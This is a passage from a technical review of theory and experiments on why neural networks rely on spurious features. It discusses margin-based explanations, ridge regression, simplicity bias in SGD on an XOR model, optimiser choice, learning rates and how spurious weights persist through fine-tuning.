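With 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, the theorem applies only if the spurious feature's standard deviation is at most 0.06. These conditions are much more extreme than those in Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 10 percent of examples in minority groups. The theorem also assumes a noisy core feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged this limit and suggested that a perfect but more complex core feature might lead to the same result.

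In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a classifier can use a spurious feature even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In their model, this depends on the scale of the spurious feature, because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight.

Take the 2,000 pictures of cows and camels, 100 of them in minority groups. Let shape be ±1 and always correct, let background be ±10, and add 3,000 noise features with variance 1. If the noise vectors of the training pictures are exactly orthogonal and have squared length 3,000, the maximum-margin classifier can be worked out by hand. The table shows what each part contributes to the margin:

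| Picture | Shape | Background | Noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, training | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Minority, training | 0.12 | −0.78 | 1.66 | 1 |
| Majority, new | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0 on average | 0.90 on average |
| Minority, new | 0.12 | −0.78 | 0 on average | −0.66 on average |

The classifier correctly classifies every training picture and 99.8 percent of new majority pictures, but about 2 percent of new minority pictures. If the background were ±1 instead of ±10, it would correctly classify about 56 percent of new minority pictures.

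This is also a geometric skew. Without the background, the classifier needs weights of total size 0.18 to fit the 100 minority pictures and 0.63 to fit all 2,000. Using the background reduces the size needed for all 2,000 to 0.34.

The example has more parameters than training pictures, but Puli and colleagues proved that a classifier can use a spurious feature it does not need even without this excess of parameters. Their theorem applies when minority examples make up less than a tenth of the data, the number of features is large relative to the number of minority examples, and the spurious feature has a large enough scale. In one experiment, they trained a linear classifier with 300 features on 1,000 examples, 90 percent of them in the majority. It fitted the training data perfectly but scored below 40 percent on test data in which only 10 percent of examples followed the training correlation.

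Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that, in a simple setting, no classifier that fits the training data perfectly can satisfy certain invariance requirements, however it was trained. A classifier that makes some training errors can satisfy them.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Sagawa and colleagues found that giving every group equal total weight in the training loss helps small models but not large ones. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent with this reweighting, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had an error of 26.6 percent and the best large one 42.4 percent. Without reweighting, models of every size had worst-group errors above 50 percent on CelebA and around 44 percent on Waterbirds, so the experiments do not show that extra parameters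 harm ordinary training.

The maximum-margin classifier depends on which examples are in the training set, not on their weights in the loss. Reweighting can therefore correct a statistical skew but not a geometric one. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size can correct both. When Sagawa and colleagues did this on CelebA, they kept 3.4 percent of the training data, and a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1 percent. Its average error was 11.1 percent, close to the 11.3 percent for the small reweighted network trained on all the data.

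### Regression in many dimensions

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a model without maximum margins or minority groups. Each input has a core part c and a spurious part s, each with d numbers. All 2d numbers are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The label is y = c·θ + ε, where θ has length 1 and ε is label noise with variance σ². The spurious part is correlated with the label only through its correlation with the core part.

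They fit the model by ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the squared size of the weights. The penalty strength λ controls the regularisation. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part of an input with that of an unrelated input and calculate

C = Cov(prediction from the new core part and the old spurious part, original label).

To test whether a model relies on the background in a photograph of a boat on blue water, one can paste a random object, such as a truck, over the boat and check whether the prediction still tends towards "boat". C measures this tendency, and it is zero if the model ignores the background. When predictions and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on such mixed inputs is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), so a larger C raises the minimum possible error.

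Without regularisation, and with enough data for a unique solution, C is zero on average over the label noise. Least squares recovers the true weights plus an error that depends only on that noise. With regularisation, and with n examples where n grows in proportion to d, C is close to

θ*ᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ*.

Here θ* is θ followed by d zeros, and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The number τ, an effective penalty that also accounts for the limited data, is the positive solution of 1 − λ/τ = tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ]/n, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

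The formula becomes simple if every number has variance 1 and each core number has correlation α with one spurious number and none with the rest:

C = α²τ/((1 + τ)² − α²).

The table uses their formulas with α = 0.9, σ² = 1 and n = 10d. The weights are relative to a true core weight of 1, and the test loss is the mean squared error on new data from the training distribution.

| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C | Test loss |
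|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 9.83 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.72 |

A small penalty moves weight onto the spurious feature because splitting weight between two correlated features gives similar predictions with a smaller sum of squares. A very large penalty shrinks all the weights, so C falls again. Test loss is lowest near λ = 0.20, where C is still rising. Tuning λ on held-out data from the training distribution therefore selects a model that relies on the spurious feature.

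Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data, this trade-off occurs when the core numbers are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Their sufficient condition is stricter than necessary. For the example above, it requires about 8,400 examples per core dimension, but the trade-off already appears with ten.

### Correlation and simplicity

Two properties of the covariance matrix affect C. One is how much the spurious part still varies once the core part is known, which a matrix called the Schur complement measures. In the example, this leftover variance is 1 − α² in every direction. Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it from 0.19 to 0.75 and lowers the peak value of C from 0.28 to 0.07.

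The other is the spurious part's variance in the direction where it varies most, which is the largest eigenvalue of its own covariance. Bombari and Mondelli treat this eigenvalue as a measure of simplicity. A plain blue background has a large eigenvalue because its pixels vary together. Their upper bound on C for small penalties rises with this eigenvalue and falls as the leftover variance grows.

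They tested the idea on photographs of boats and trucks by partly whitening the backgrounds, which spreads the variance more evenly across directions. More whitening reduced C but increased the test loss, because the background had helped predict the label.

### Wide models with a hidden penalty

Unregularised regression learns no spurious correlation on average, but when Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks with almost no penalty on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, C stayed well above zero. They explained this with a random-features model, which passes the input through a fixed layer of p random nonlinear units and trains only the weights on their outputs.

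They proved that when p grows sufficiently faster than n, this model's predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs, with a penalty of

λ̃ = 2d·μ̃²/(μ₁²n) + 2d·λ/(μ₁²p).

Here μ₁ measures the linear part of each unit's response and μ̃ measures the nonlinear part. The first term is positive even when λ is zero, so the wide model behaves as if it had a penalty. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the commonly used tanh unit gives an effective penalty of about 0.05, and C was clearly positive. A nearly linear unit gives an effective penalty of about 0.005, and C was close to zero.

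In the proof, the penalty comes from a constant in the similarity between training inputs as the random units represent them. This similarity is approximately the inputs' ordinary linear similarity plus the constant, which is added only when an input is compared with itself. The constant lets the model fit each example separately, as the noise features do in the model of Sagawa and colleagues.

For a fixed λ, adding units makes the second term smaller, so the effective penalty falls towards a minimum. Since C first rises and then falls as the penalty increases, a larger model could rely on the spurious feature more or less than a smaller one.

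### Where the assumptions differ

| Work | Core feature | Training | Main reason for reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Determines the label | Maximum margin, or gradient descent stopped early | Hard examples are mostly in the majority, or training is too short |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Noisy | Maximum margin, many noise features | Fewer examples to memorise |
| Puli and colleagues | Determines the label | Maximum margin | Spurious feature has a larger scale |
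| Bombari and Mondelli | Determines the label except for label noise | Ridge regression | Penalty divides weight between correlated features |

All of these explanations except early stopping involve a training procedure that favours small weights. Holstege and colleagues showed that such a procedure favours high-variance features. For the same effect on the scores across the training data, the penalty on a weight is inversely proportional to the variance in its direction, so a direction with 100 times the variance incurs one hundredth of the penalty. Whitening a trained network's features before fitting a new last layer removes this advantage, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the spurious negation words may not be a high-variance feature.

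The results on regularisation seem to conflict. A small penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature in the model of Bombari and Mondelli, but Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong one improved worst-group accuracy in large reweighted models, because it stopped them from fitting every training example. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, also found that a penalty could help. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, and networks learned the association from as few as one to three images among at least 50,000. Larger networks did not always learn it more easily. A pattern this rare adds little variance to the data, so a penalty on large weights suppresses it, whereas a common background has high variance, so a model can use it with small weights.

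Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem comes from maximising the margin. Puli and colleagues proposed loss functions that push all training margins towards the same value. In their model, the core feature has exactly the same strength in every example, so with fewer features than examples, only a classifier that relies entirely on the core feature can make all the margins equal. But in the earlier example with hard and easy cows, the shape-only classifier has margins ranging from 1 to at least 5, so equalising the margins would not lead to it.

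Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) showed in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that classifiers can still rely on a spurious feature when training limits the margins, and that this also happens with squared error and unlimited data. In their model, each group forms a cluster. If the cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1, the weight on a cluster's direction is π/(π + σ²), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With no variance, every cluster gets a weight of 1. With σ² = 0.1, a majority group with 47.5 percent of the data gets 0.83 and a minority group with 2.5 percent gets 0.20. Orthogonal centres are a strong assumption because they mean that cows on grass and cows on sand have no average feature in common.

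## Which feature gradient descent learns first

Margin arguments concern the classifier that training eventually reaches. The order in which a network learns features also matters, because learning one feature early can slow or prevent learning another. Networks tend to learn features that a simple function can extract before features that need a complex one, a tendency called simplicity bias.

Shah and colleagues showed an extreme case in 2020, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits. They trained networks on Dominoes images, which paired 0s with photographs of cars and 1s with photographs of trucks, so both halves matched the label perfectly. The networks' predictions depended only on the digit and did not change when the photograph was swapped. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles made no difference. The 2026 paper examines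 only the strongest components of trained networks and finds that they generally do pick up the photograph, so a network can learn a feature without that feature affecting its predictions.

"Simple" has several meanings in this literature. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training dynamics, describes experiments in which networks first learned differences between the classes' averages, then differences in their correlations, and later more complicated statistics. A separate line of work finds that networks learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. *Position* also suggests that networks may just be biased toward frequent patterns, which may tend to be simple in real data.

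### An XOR label with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a case in which the core feature is a correlation and the spurious feature is an average. Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1:

- The label y is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they agree. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR.
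- The third coordinate equals the label except in a share λ of examples, which form the minority groups.
- The other d − 3 coordinates are coin flips.

The third coordinate averages 1 − 2λ in one class and −(1 − 2λ) in the other, so a linear classifier can use it. The first and second coordinates each average zero in both classes and separate the classes only through their product, which a linear classifier cannot compute.

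The network has one hidden layer of p ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Four units can compute the label exactly, as ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers on the logistic loss, using a fresh random batch of examples at every step.

This set-up rules out two of the earlier explanations for reliance on a spurious feature. The core feature determines the label without noise, and the network trains on each batch only once, so it has no fixed training set to memorise.

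### Three phases of training

At the start, the network's outputs are close to zero, so every example has about the same prediction error. The update to a hidden unit's input weights is the average of y·x over the inputs that activate the unit, multiplied by the unit's output weight. For the third coordinate, which is the spurious feature, this average is about ½ − λ, or 0.45 when λ = 0.05, so the unit starts learning that feature at the first step even if it has no existing weight on it. For the first two coordinates, the average would be zero, except that the unit's existing weights on them slightly affect which inputs activate it. The XOR feature can therefore grow only in proportion to the weight it already has, which at random initialisation is about 1/√d of the unit's total.

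LaBonte and Muthukumar divide what follows into three phases, where η is the learning rate, or step size:

- **Phase Ia** lasts about √(log d/d)/η steps. In every unit, the weight on the spurious coordinate takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
- **Phase Ib** lasts about log log d/η steps. The spurious weight grows exponentially. The XOR weight also compounds, but from a much smaller base. By the end, the network's prediction on a typical input is just the third coordinate.
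- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, so the spurious weight grows more slowly. The same large margins suppress the growth of the XOR weight exponentially.

Their main theorem covers the whole training run. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, accuracy on the majority groups tends to 1 and accuracy on the minority groups tends to 0. The theorem requires a small enough learning rate, more than about log⁵ d hidden units, small initial weights, batches much larger than d·log⁶ d, and a minority share λ that shrinks faster than 1/log d.

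Glasgow (2024) had already proved that, without a spurious feature, this kind of network learns XOR from a number of examples that is about d times a power of log d. The new theorem applies at that sample size, up to a factor of log log d, if the initial weights are only moderately small. If the weights are much smaller, the theorem covers the same number of training steps as Glasgow's result but uses far larger batches. In both cases, the network might still learn XOR later if training continues.

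### What the condition on λ excludes

The condition on λ requires the minority share to approach zero as the inputs get larger. The quantity 1/log d falls slowly, from 0.22 at d = 100 to 0.07 at d = 1,000,000. The condition is about a limit, so no single dataset satisfies or violates it. But a share fixed at 5 percent, as in the cow and camel pictures, violates it as d grows.

Minority examples can be numerous even when their share vanishes. If λ is 1/log² d, every batch contains more than d of them. The network still fails to learn XOR from these examples, at least for the length of training that the theorem covers, because they contribute too little to the gradient compared with the majority.

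Only Phase II needs the condition. In that phase, the spurious weight grows at a rate proportional to 1 − λ − σ(γ), where γ is the average margin that the spurious feature gives to majority examples and σ turns a score into a probability. Growth stops at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.94 for λ = 0.05. If λ shrinks quickly enough, training ends before γ reaches this value. If λ is constant, γ reaches it and can overshoot. Errors on minority examples then push the spurious weight back down, which weakens the suppression of the XOR weight.

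LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence about what happens next. In simulations with d = 100 and ten hidden units, several units learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps when λ was large enough. Those units had little weight on the spurious coordinate, while other units kept their weight on it, so the network split into two separate parts. A larger λ made the XOR part larger, but the network never fully lost the spurious feature. In similar simulations with 50 units and large λ, the network eventually classified all majority and minority examples correctly.

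They also solved an idealised version with a single unit. It starts with the spurious weight at its ceiling and a small XOR weight w₀. The XOR weight then grows at the rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*, where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), and overtakes the spurious weight at time log(√γ*/w₀)/R. From that point on, minority examples are classified correctly. The table applies the formula with w₀ = 0.01:

| Minority share λ | Ceiling γ* | Time until XOR overtakes | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
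|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 11 | 226 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 13 | 253 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 18 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 404 | 8,070 |

In this idealisation the XOR feature always dominates eventually, but this takes a long time when exceptions are rare. There is still no proof for a whole network with constant λ. The theorem's proof method does not extend to this case because it requires the majority and minority margins to be equal and opposite, which they are not in simulations with larger λ.

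In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the features a network learns depend on the amount of data. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections. Suppose a rule based on background is wrong for 5 percent of examples. The corrections take about 0.29 bits per example, averaged over all examples, so a perfect rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description only above about 35,000 examples. If the background rule is wrong for 0.1 percent, the threshold is about 880,000. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicts.

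### What last-layer retraining can recover

With constant λ, last-layer retraining should work if other networks split into separate parts as the simulated ones did. The other case suggests that it won't work.

If λ shrinks as the theorem requires, retraining the last layer can recover almost nothing. At the end of training, x₃ alone determines which hidden units are active on a typical input. All typical inputs with x₃ = +1 therefore activate the same units, and each unit's output is a linear function of the input on those inputs. With any new last layer, the network is still linear on those inputs, so it cannot compute XOR. Worst-group accuracy after retraining therefore cannot be much above 50 percent, even if the retraining data are perfectly balanced. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this kind of failure on some Dominoes images.

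Just Train Twice uses the errors of a briefly trained first network to choose its example weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this network must train at least until the end of Phase Ib, or its errors may not identify the minority groups. Discarding majority examples raises λ, which slows the initial growth of the spurious weight.

### Groups that separate early

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that majority and minority groups separate within the first steps of training. In their model, each input is the sum of a core vector for its class, a spurious vector such as "grass" or "sand", and Gaussian noise. All core and spurious vectors are orthogonal. The network has two layers and trains on squared error. The result holds when both the network's width and the number of examples exceed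 d^(1+α), where d is the input dimension and α is a small positive constant.

Their proof uses an earlier result that such a network behaves almost like a linear model at first. Apart from small error terms and a factor common to both, the contributions to the output for class c after t steps are

core: t·‖v_c‖²·n_c/n and spurious: t·‖v_s‖²·(n_cs − n_c′s)/n.

Here ‖v‖ is the length of a feature's vector, n_c is the number of examples in the class, and n_cs and n_c′s are the numbers of examples with that spurious feature in this class and in the other class. For the 2,000 cow and camel pictures, the two fractions are 1,000/2,000 = 0.50 and (950 − 50)/2,000 = 0.45. If all the vectors have length 1, the output grows in proportion to 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 for a cow on grass and 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 for a cow on sand. The network labels both correctly, but its smaller outputs for cows on sand already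 distinguish them from cows on grass.

If the spurious vector is more than about 5 percent longer than the core vector, the output for a cow on sand initially moves towards "camel". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a stricter condition for simplicity bias in a linear model with one core and one spurious feature. The spurious feature's strength times 2α − 1 must exceed the core feature's strength, where α is now the majority share. The spurious feature must therefore be more than about 11 percent stronger than the core feature when the majority share is 95 percent, and more than twice as strong when it is 75 percent.

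Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also proved that slightly later in training, after about d·log d/η steps, the core feature contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output on majority examples if minority groups make up a vanishing share of the data. Here R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features. With R_s = 0.1 and R_c = 1, this limit is 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. With equal ratios it is 1.41, which is too high to restrict the contribution.

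This theorem explains reliance on a spurious feature only when the core feature is noisier. Both features in its model are linear, and the "simpler" one has less noise. In the XOR model, neither feature is noisy, and the spurious one is simpler because a linear function can compute it. A linearised analysis could not describe how a network learns XOR, so LaBonte and Muthukumar had to follow the nonlinear network throughout.

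Early separation can be used to infer groups without group labels. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits and found that colour almost entirely determined its output for the first two passes through the data. Their method, SPARE, clusters the outputs at this stage and then samples more often from the small clusters. On a subset of ImageNet with no known spurious features, it improved accuracy on the minority groups it found by up to 23.2 percent over other methods that infer groups.

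### How the optimiser changes the order

Ordinary gradient descent learns strong features first. In a linear model trained on squared error, the weight on a direction with variance s reaches a share 1 − e^(−st) of its final value after time t. By the time a direction with variance 1 is 90 percent learned, one with variance 0.1 is 21 percent learned. Many optimisers change this by preconditioning, which means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step.

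Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, studied preconditioners of the form Σᵖ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. A direction with variance s then influences training in proportion to s^(p+1). If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, it has 100 times the influence under ordinary gradient descent (p = 0), 10 times at p = −0.5 and the same influence at p = −1. They proved for a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs that raising p shifts the learned feature towards high-variance directions, although every p reaches the same minimum loss.

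To test this on images, they added a faint noise pattern to handwritten digits, with a different pattern for each digit class. Both the digit and the pattern predicted the label in training. At test time, they changed one of the two so that it no longer matched the label. Every optimiser in the table scored above 99 percent on new data from the training distribution, but accuracy on the shifted data, in percent, varied widely:

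| Optimiser | Approximate p | Digit is the core feature | Noise pattern is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 1 | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| Gradient descent | 0 | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| Adam | −0.5 | 49.7 | 68.6 |
| AdaHessian | −1 | 36.4 | 74.0 |
| K-FAC | −1 | 21.6 | 88.7 |

The digit has high variance and the pattern has low variance, so the ranking of the optimisers reverses when the two swap roles. In a similar test on small colour photographs, only K-FAC favoured the low-variance feature, and its results varied a lot between runs. AdaHessian did worse than ordinary SGD on one version of the test and no better than chance on the other, so the approximate value of p does not always predict the result.

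Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weak features grow faster than they would under SGD. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two optimisers on Dominoes images in which the digit matched the label 95 percent of the time and the car or truck always did. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8 percent with SGD and 14.2 percent with Adam. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these to 71.0 and 84.7 percent. Adam's advantage before retraining was modest, but its representation contained more of the core feature.

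They also proved that the two optimisers can learn different functions from the same data. In their model, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary using one coordinate, while a simplified Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient, learned a bent boundary using both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss.

Muon, a newer optimiser, goes further by adjusting each layer's gradient matrix so that all its non-zero singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are about equal. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* that a simplified version of Muon learns all the main directions in the data at the same rate. When they fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA and MultiNLI, Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on both. It did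 about as well as Adam on CelebA and slightly worse on MultiNLI.

SGD can still be the better choice when there are spurious features. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) marked each handwritten digit with a single pixel whose position indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, the model trained with SGD relied mostly on the digit and did better than the one trained with Muon on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. SGD's bias toward the dominant feature helps if that feature is the core one. This also explains why Adam beats SGD on Dominoes but does worse than gradient descent in the second-to-last column of the table above.

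Preconditioning by the input covariance Σ would not help in the XOR model, because every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Σ is therefore the identity matrix, and multiplying the gradient by any power of it leaves the gradient unchanged. The spurious feature is easier to learn because it is linear, and the covariance matrix does not capture that.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. Barsbey and colleagues, in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), trained networks at many learning rates, usually until they fitted all the training data. They tested most of these networks on data in which the spurious feature was independent of the label. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracies, in percent, over each range of learning rates. ResNet18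 and ResNet50 are standard image networks, and ResNet50 is the deeper of the two.

| Dataset and network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Coloured digits, ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Coloured digits, ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Ten-class Dominoes, ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Pairs of digits, ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0 | 95.7 |

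Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. On the coloured digits, the larger networks had a lower minimum accuracy across learning rates than the small one, but a higher maximum. Comparing network sizes at a single learning rate could therefore make either the small network or the larger ones look more accurate.

In their explanation, the network at first follows the spurious feature and gets minority examples wrong. Large steps make the network's scores grow quickly, so these errors become confident. Suppose 2.5 percent of examples are in the minority, and the network's scores favour the spurious answer by k on every example. Minority examples then account for about 10 percent of the logistic loss when k = 1, 62 percent when k = 3 and 95 percent when k = 5. Confident errors thus act like giving the minority groups more weight in the data. Across their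 experiments, test accuracy was strongly correlated with the largest share of the loss that minority examples reached during training.

The calculation applies to any network with large scores, whatever the learning rate. To explain the difference between learning rates, Barsbey and colleagues suggest that a small rate lets a network keep the part that uses the spurious feature and memorise the minority examples, while a large rate disrupts that part whenever it makes confident mistakes. They observed this disruption in individual units but did not prove that it causes the improvement, and they describe their account as far from complete.

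The gain was smaller in the test that most resembled ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on CelebA with a variant of Adam, at learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9 to 48.2 percent.

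## Why a spurious feature can survive fine-tuning

Gradient descent can leave some pretrained weights unchanged during fine-tuning. If one of those weights belongs to a spurious feature, the fine-tuned model inherits that feature.

### Changes stay within the span of the new data

In a linear model that scores an input x as w·x, the gradient of the squared error or logistic loss on each example is a multiple of x. For squared error with label y, it is 2(w·x − y)x. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights, so the total change after any number of steps lies in the span of those inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

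Let u be a direction orthogonal to every input in the fine-tuning data. Adding any weighted sum of those inputs to w leaves u·w unchanged, so the model responds to u exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues used this argument to explain why a feature planted in the pretraining data might survive. They assumed fewer fine-tuning examples than input dimensions, which guarantees that such directions exist. With 1,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, at least 9,000 independent directions are orthogonal to every example.

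The argument holds for any noise, step size or length of training, but only for plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, which can move the update out of the span of the inputs. For example, if the only input is (2, 1), plain gradient descent never changes the weight on the orthogonal direction (1, −2), but an update that keeps only the signs of the gradient moves along (1, 1) and does change it. A feature with its own coordinate survives under Adam too if that coordinate is always zero in the new data, because its gradient is then always zero.

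For squared error, the end point has an exact formula. When many sets of weights fit the new data perfectly, gradient descent converges to the set nearest its starting point, a standard result that Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use to study forgetting. From pretrained weights w₀, it ends at

w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀),

where the rows of X are the new inputs, y holds their labels and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. The second term is the smallest change that corrects every error on the new data.

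### An example with three weights

Suppose a model has one weight for each of three features. The first feature is spurious and was useful in pretraining, the second is the core feature, and the third is spurious and predicts the label only in the fine-tuning data. The pretrained weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). In the fine-tuning data the first feature is absent and the other two equal the label y, which is +1 or −1, so every input is (0, y, y).

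The pretrained model predicts 0.5y on these inputs, half the correct value. The gradient is zero for the first weight and equal for the other two. The sum of those two weights has to rise from 0.5 to 1, so each gains 0.25, and training ends with weights (0.5, 0.75, 0.25).

The table gives the score multiplied by the label, so a positive number means a correct answer. The model trained from scratch starts at zero and ends at (0, 0.5, 0.5).

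| Test input | Pretrained | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features agree with the label | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| First feature reversed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third feature reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fine-tuned model gives the right answer when only one of the two spurious features reverses. When both reverse, its score is exactly zero, and any more weight on the spurious features would make the answer wrong. Testing the features one at a time would miss this problem.

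Pretraining also helps because it had already given the core feature a weight of 0.5, so fine-tuning put only 0.25 on the new spurious feature, half as much as training from scratch.

Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) state the argument in general form in *LEVI*. Their first lemma is that training on data with a spurious feature gives that feature a non-zero weight. Their second, which they credit to Xue and colleagues (2023), is that an inherited weight stays non-zero if its feature is absent from the new data. So the spurious features from pretraining and fine-tuning both affect the fine-tuned model. The first lemma needs more conditions than they list, since Bombari and Mondelli showed that unregularised regression can give a spurious feature zero weight on average. Roh and colleagues also limit their analysis to cases where the pretraining and fine-tuning data have different spurious features.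 If the first feature in the example still matched the label, the pretrained model would already fit every new input and fine-tuning would change nothing.

They conclude that a fine-tuned model can generalise worse than both the pretrained model and one trained from scratch. In their worked example, the correct weights are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), and the first and last features are spurious:

- Pretrained: (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
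- From scratch: (0, 0, 1, 1, 1)
- Fine-tuned: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

On the four test inputs, the average absolute error is 1 for the first two models and 2 for the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's error is larger only because the two spurious features always have the same value in these inputs, so their errors add up. If the two features varied independently, all three models would have an average absolute error of 1. The fine-tuned model would then predict the correct sign 75 percent of the time, and the other two would do so 50 percent of the time.

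Roh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products, tested it on 20 distribution shifts, and found the ordering they had predicted. But those tests don't isolate spurious features as the cause.

### When the feature appears in the new data

The orthogonality premise fails if the inherited feature also appears in the fine-tuning data. Suppose it has mean zero and variance v there, and is independent of both the label and the core feature. The average squared error then splits into one part that depends only on the core weight and another equal to v·w_s², where w_s is the spurious weight. Gradient descent on half this error, with very small steps, gives

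w_s(t) = w_s(0)·e^(−vt).

The weight on the spurious feature decays to zero at a rate set by the feature's variance. If the feature is +1 or −1 at random in a fraction q of the examples and zero in the rest, its variance is q. The last column below shows how much of the spurious weight is left when a core feature with variance 1 is 99 percent learned.

| Examples with the spurious feature | Time for its weight to halve | Weight left when the core feature is learned |
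|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 63.1% |
| 1% | 69 | 95.5% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 99.5% |

Balancing a rare feature across the classes therefore does little if training stops once the model has learned the new task. Adding more balanced examples of the feature speeds up the decay because it raises the feature's variance.

The spurious weight decays more slowly under losses whose gradients shrink as the model becomes confident. For example, a model can be trained with exponential loss on the four-point cow and camel task, with the background now independent of the label. If the core weight starts at 0 and the spurious weight at 1, the spurious weight is still 0.10 at t = 10 and 0.012 at t = 100. With squared error, it would be about 0.00005 at t = 10.

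### Partial overlap

An inherited feature can also share part of its direction with the new inputs. Suppose the pretrained model puts all its weight on the spurious feature, and every fine-tuning input has a core value of y and a spurious value of r·y. Fitting these inputs with the smallest possible change gives:

| r | Spurious weight (starts at 1) | Core weight (starts at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
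| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning increases the spurious feature's weight if the feature weakly agrees with the label in the new data, and reduces it by more than half if the feature weakly disagrees.

Evron and colleagues measure the overlap between two datasets by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one dataset's span and a direction in the other's. Each later angle is the smallest among directions orthogonal to those already chosen. They assume that a single set of weights can fit both datasets. If every angle is 0 or 90 degrees, training on the second dataset never changes predictions on the first. With a single angle θ between those values, the worst-case error after training once on each dataset, averaged over the two, is ½cos²θ·sin²θ in their normalised units. This is 0.125 at 45 degrees and 0.031 at 15 or 75 degrees.

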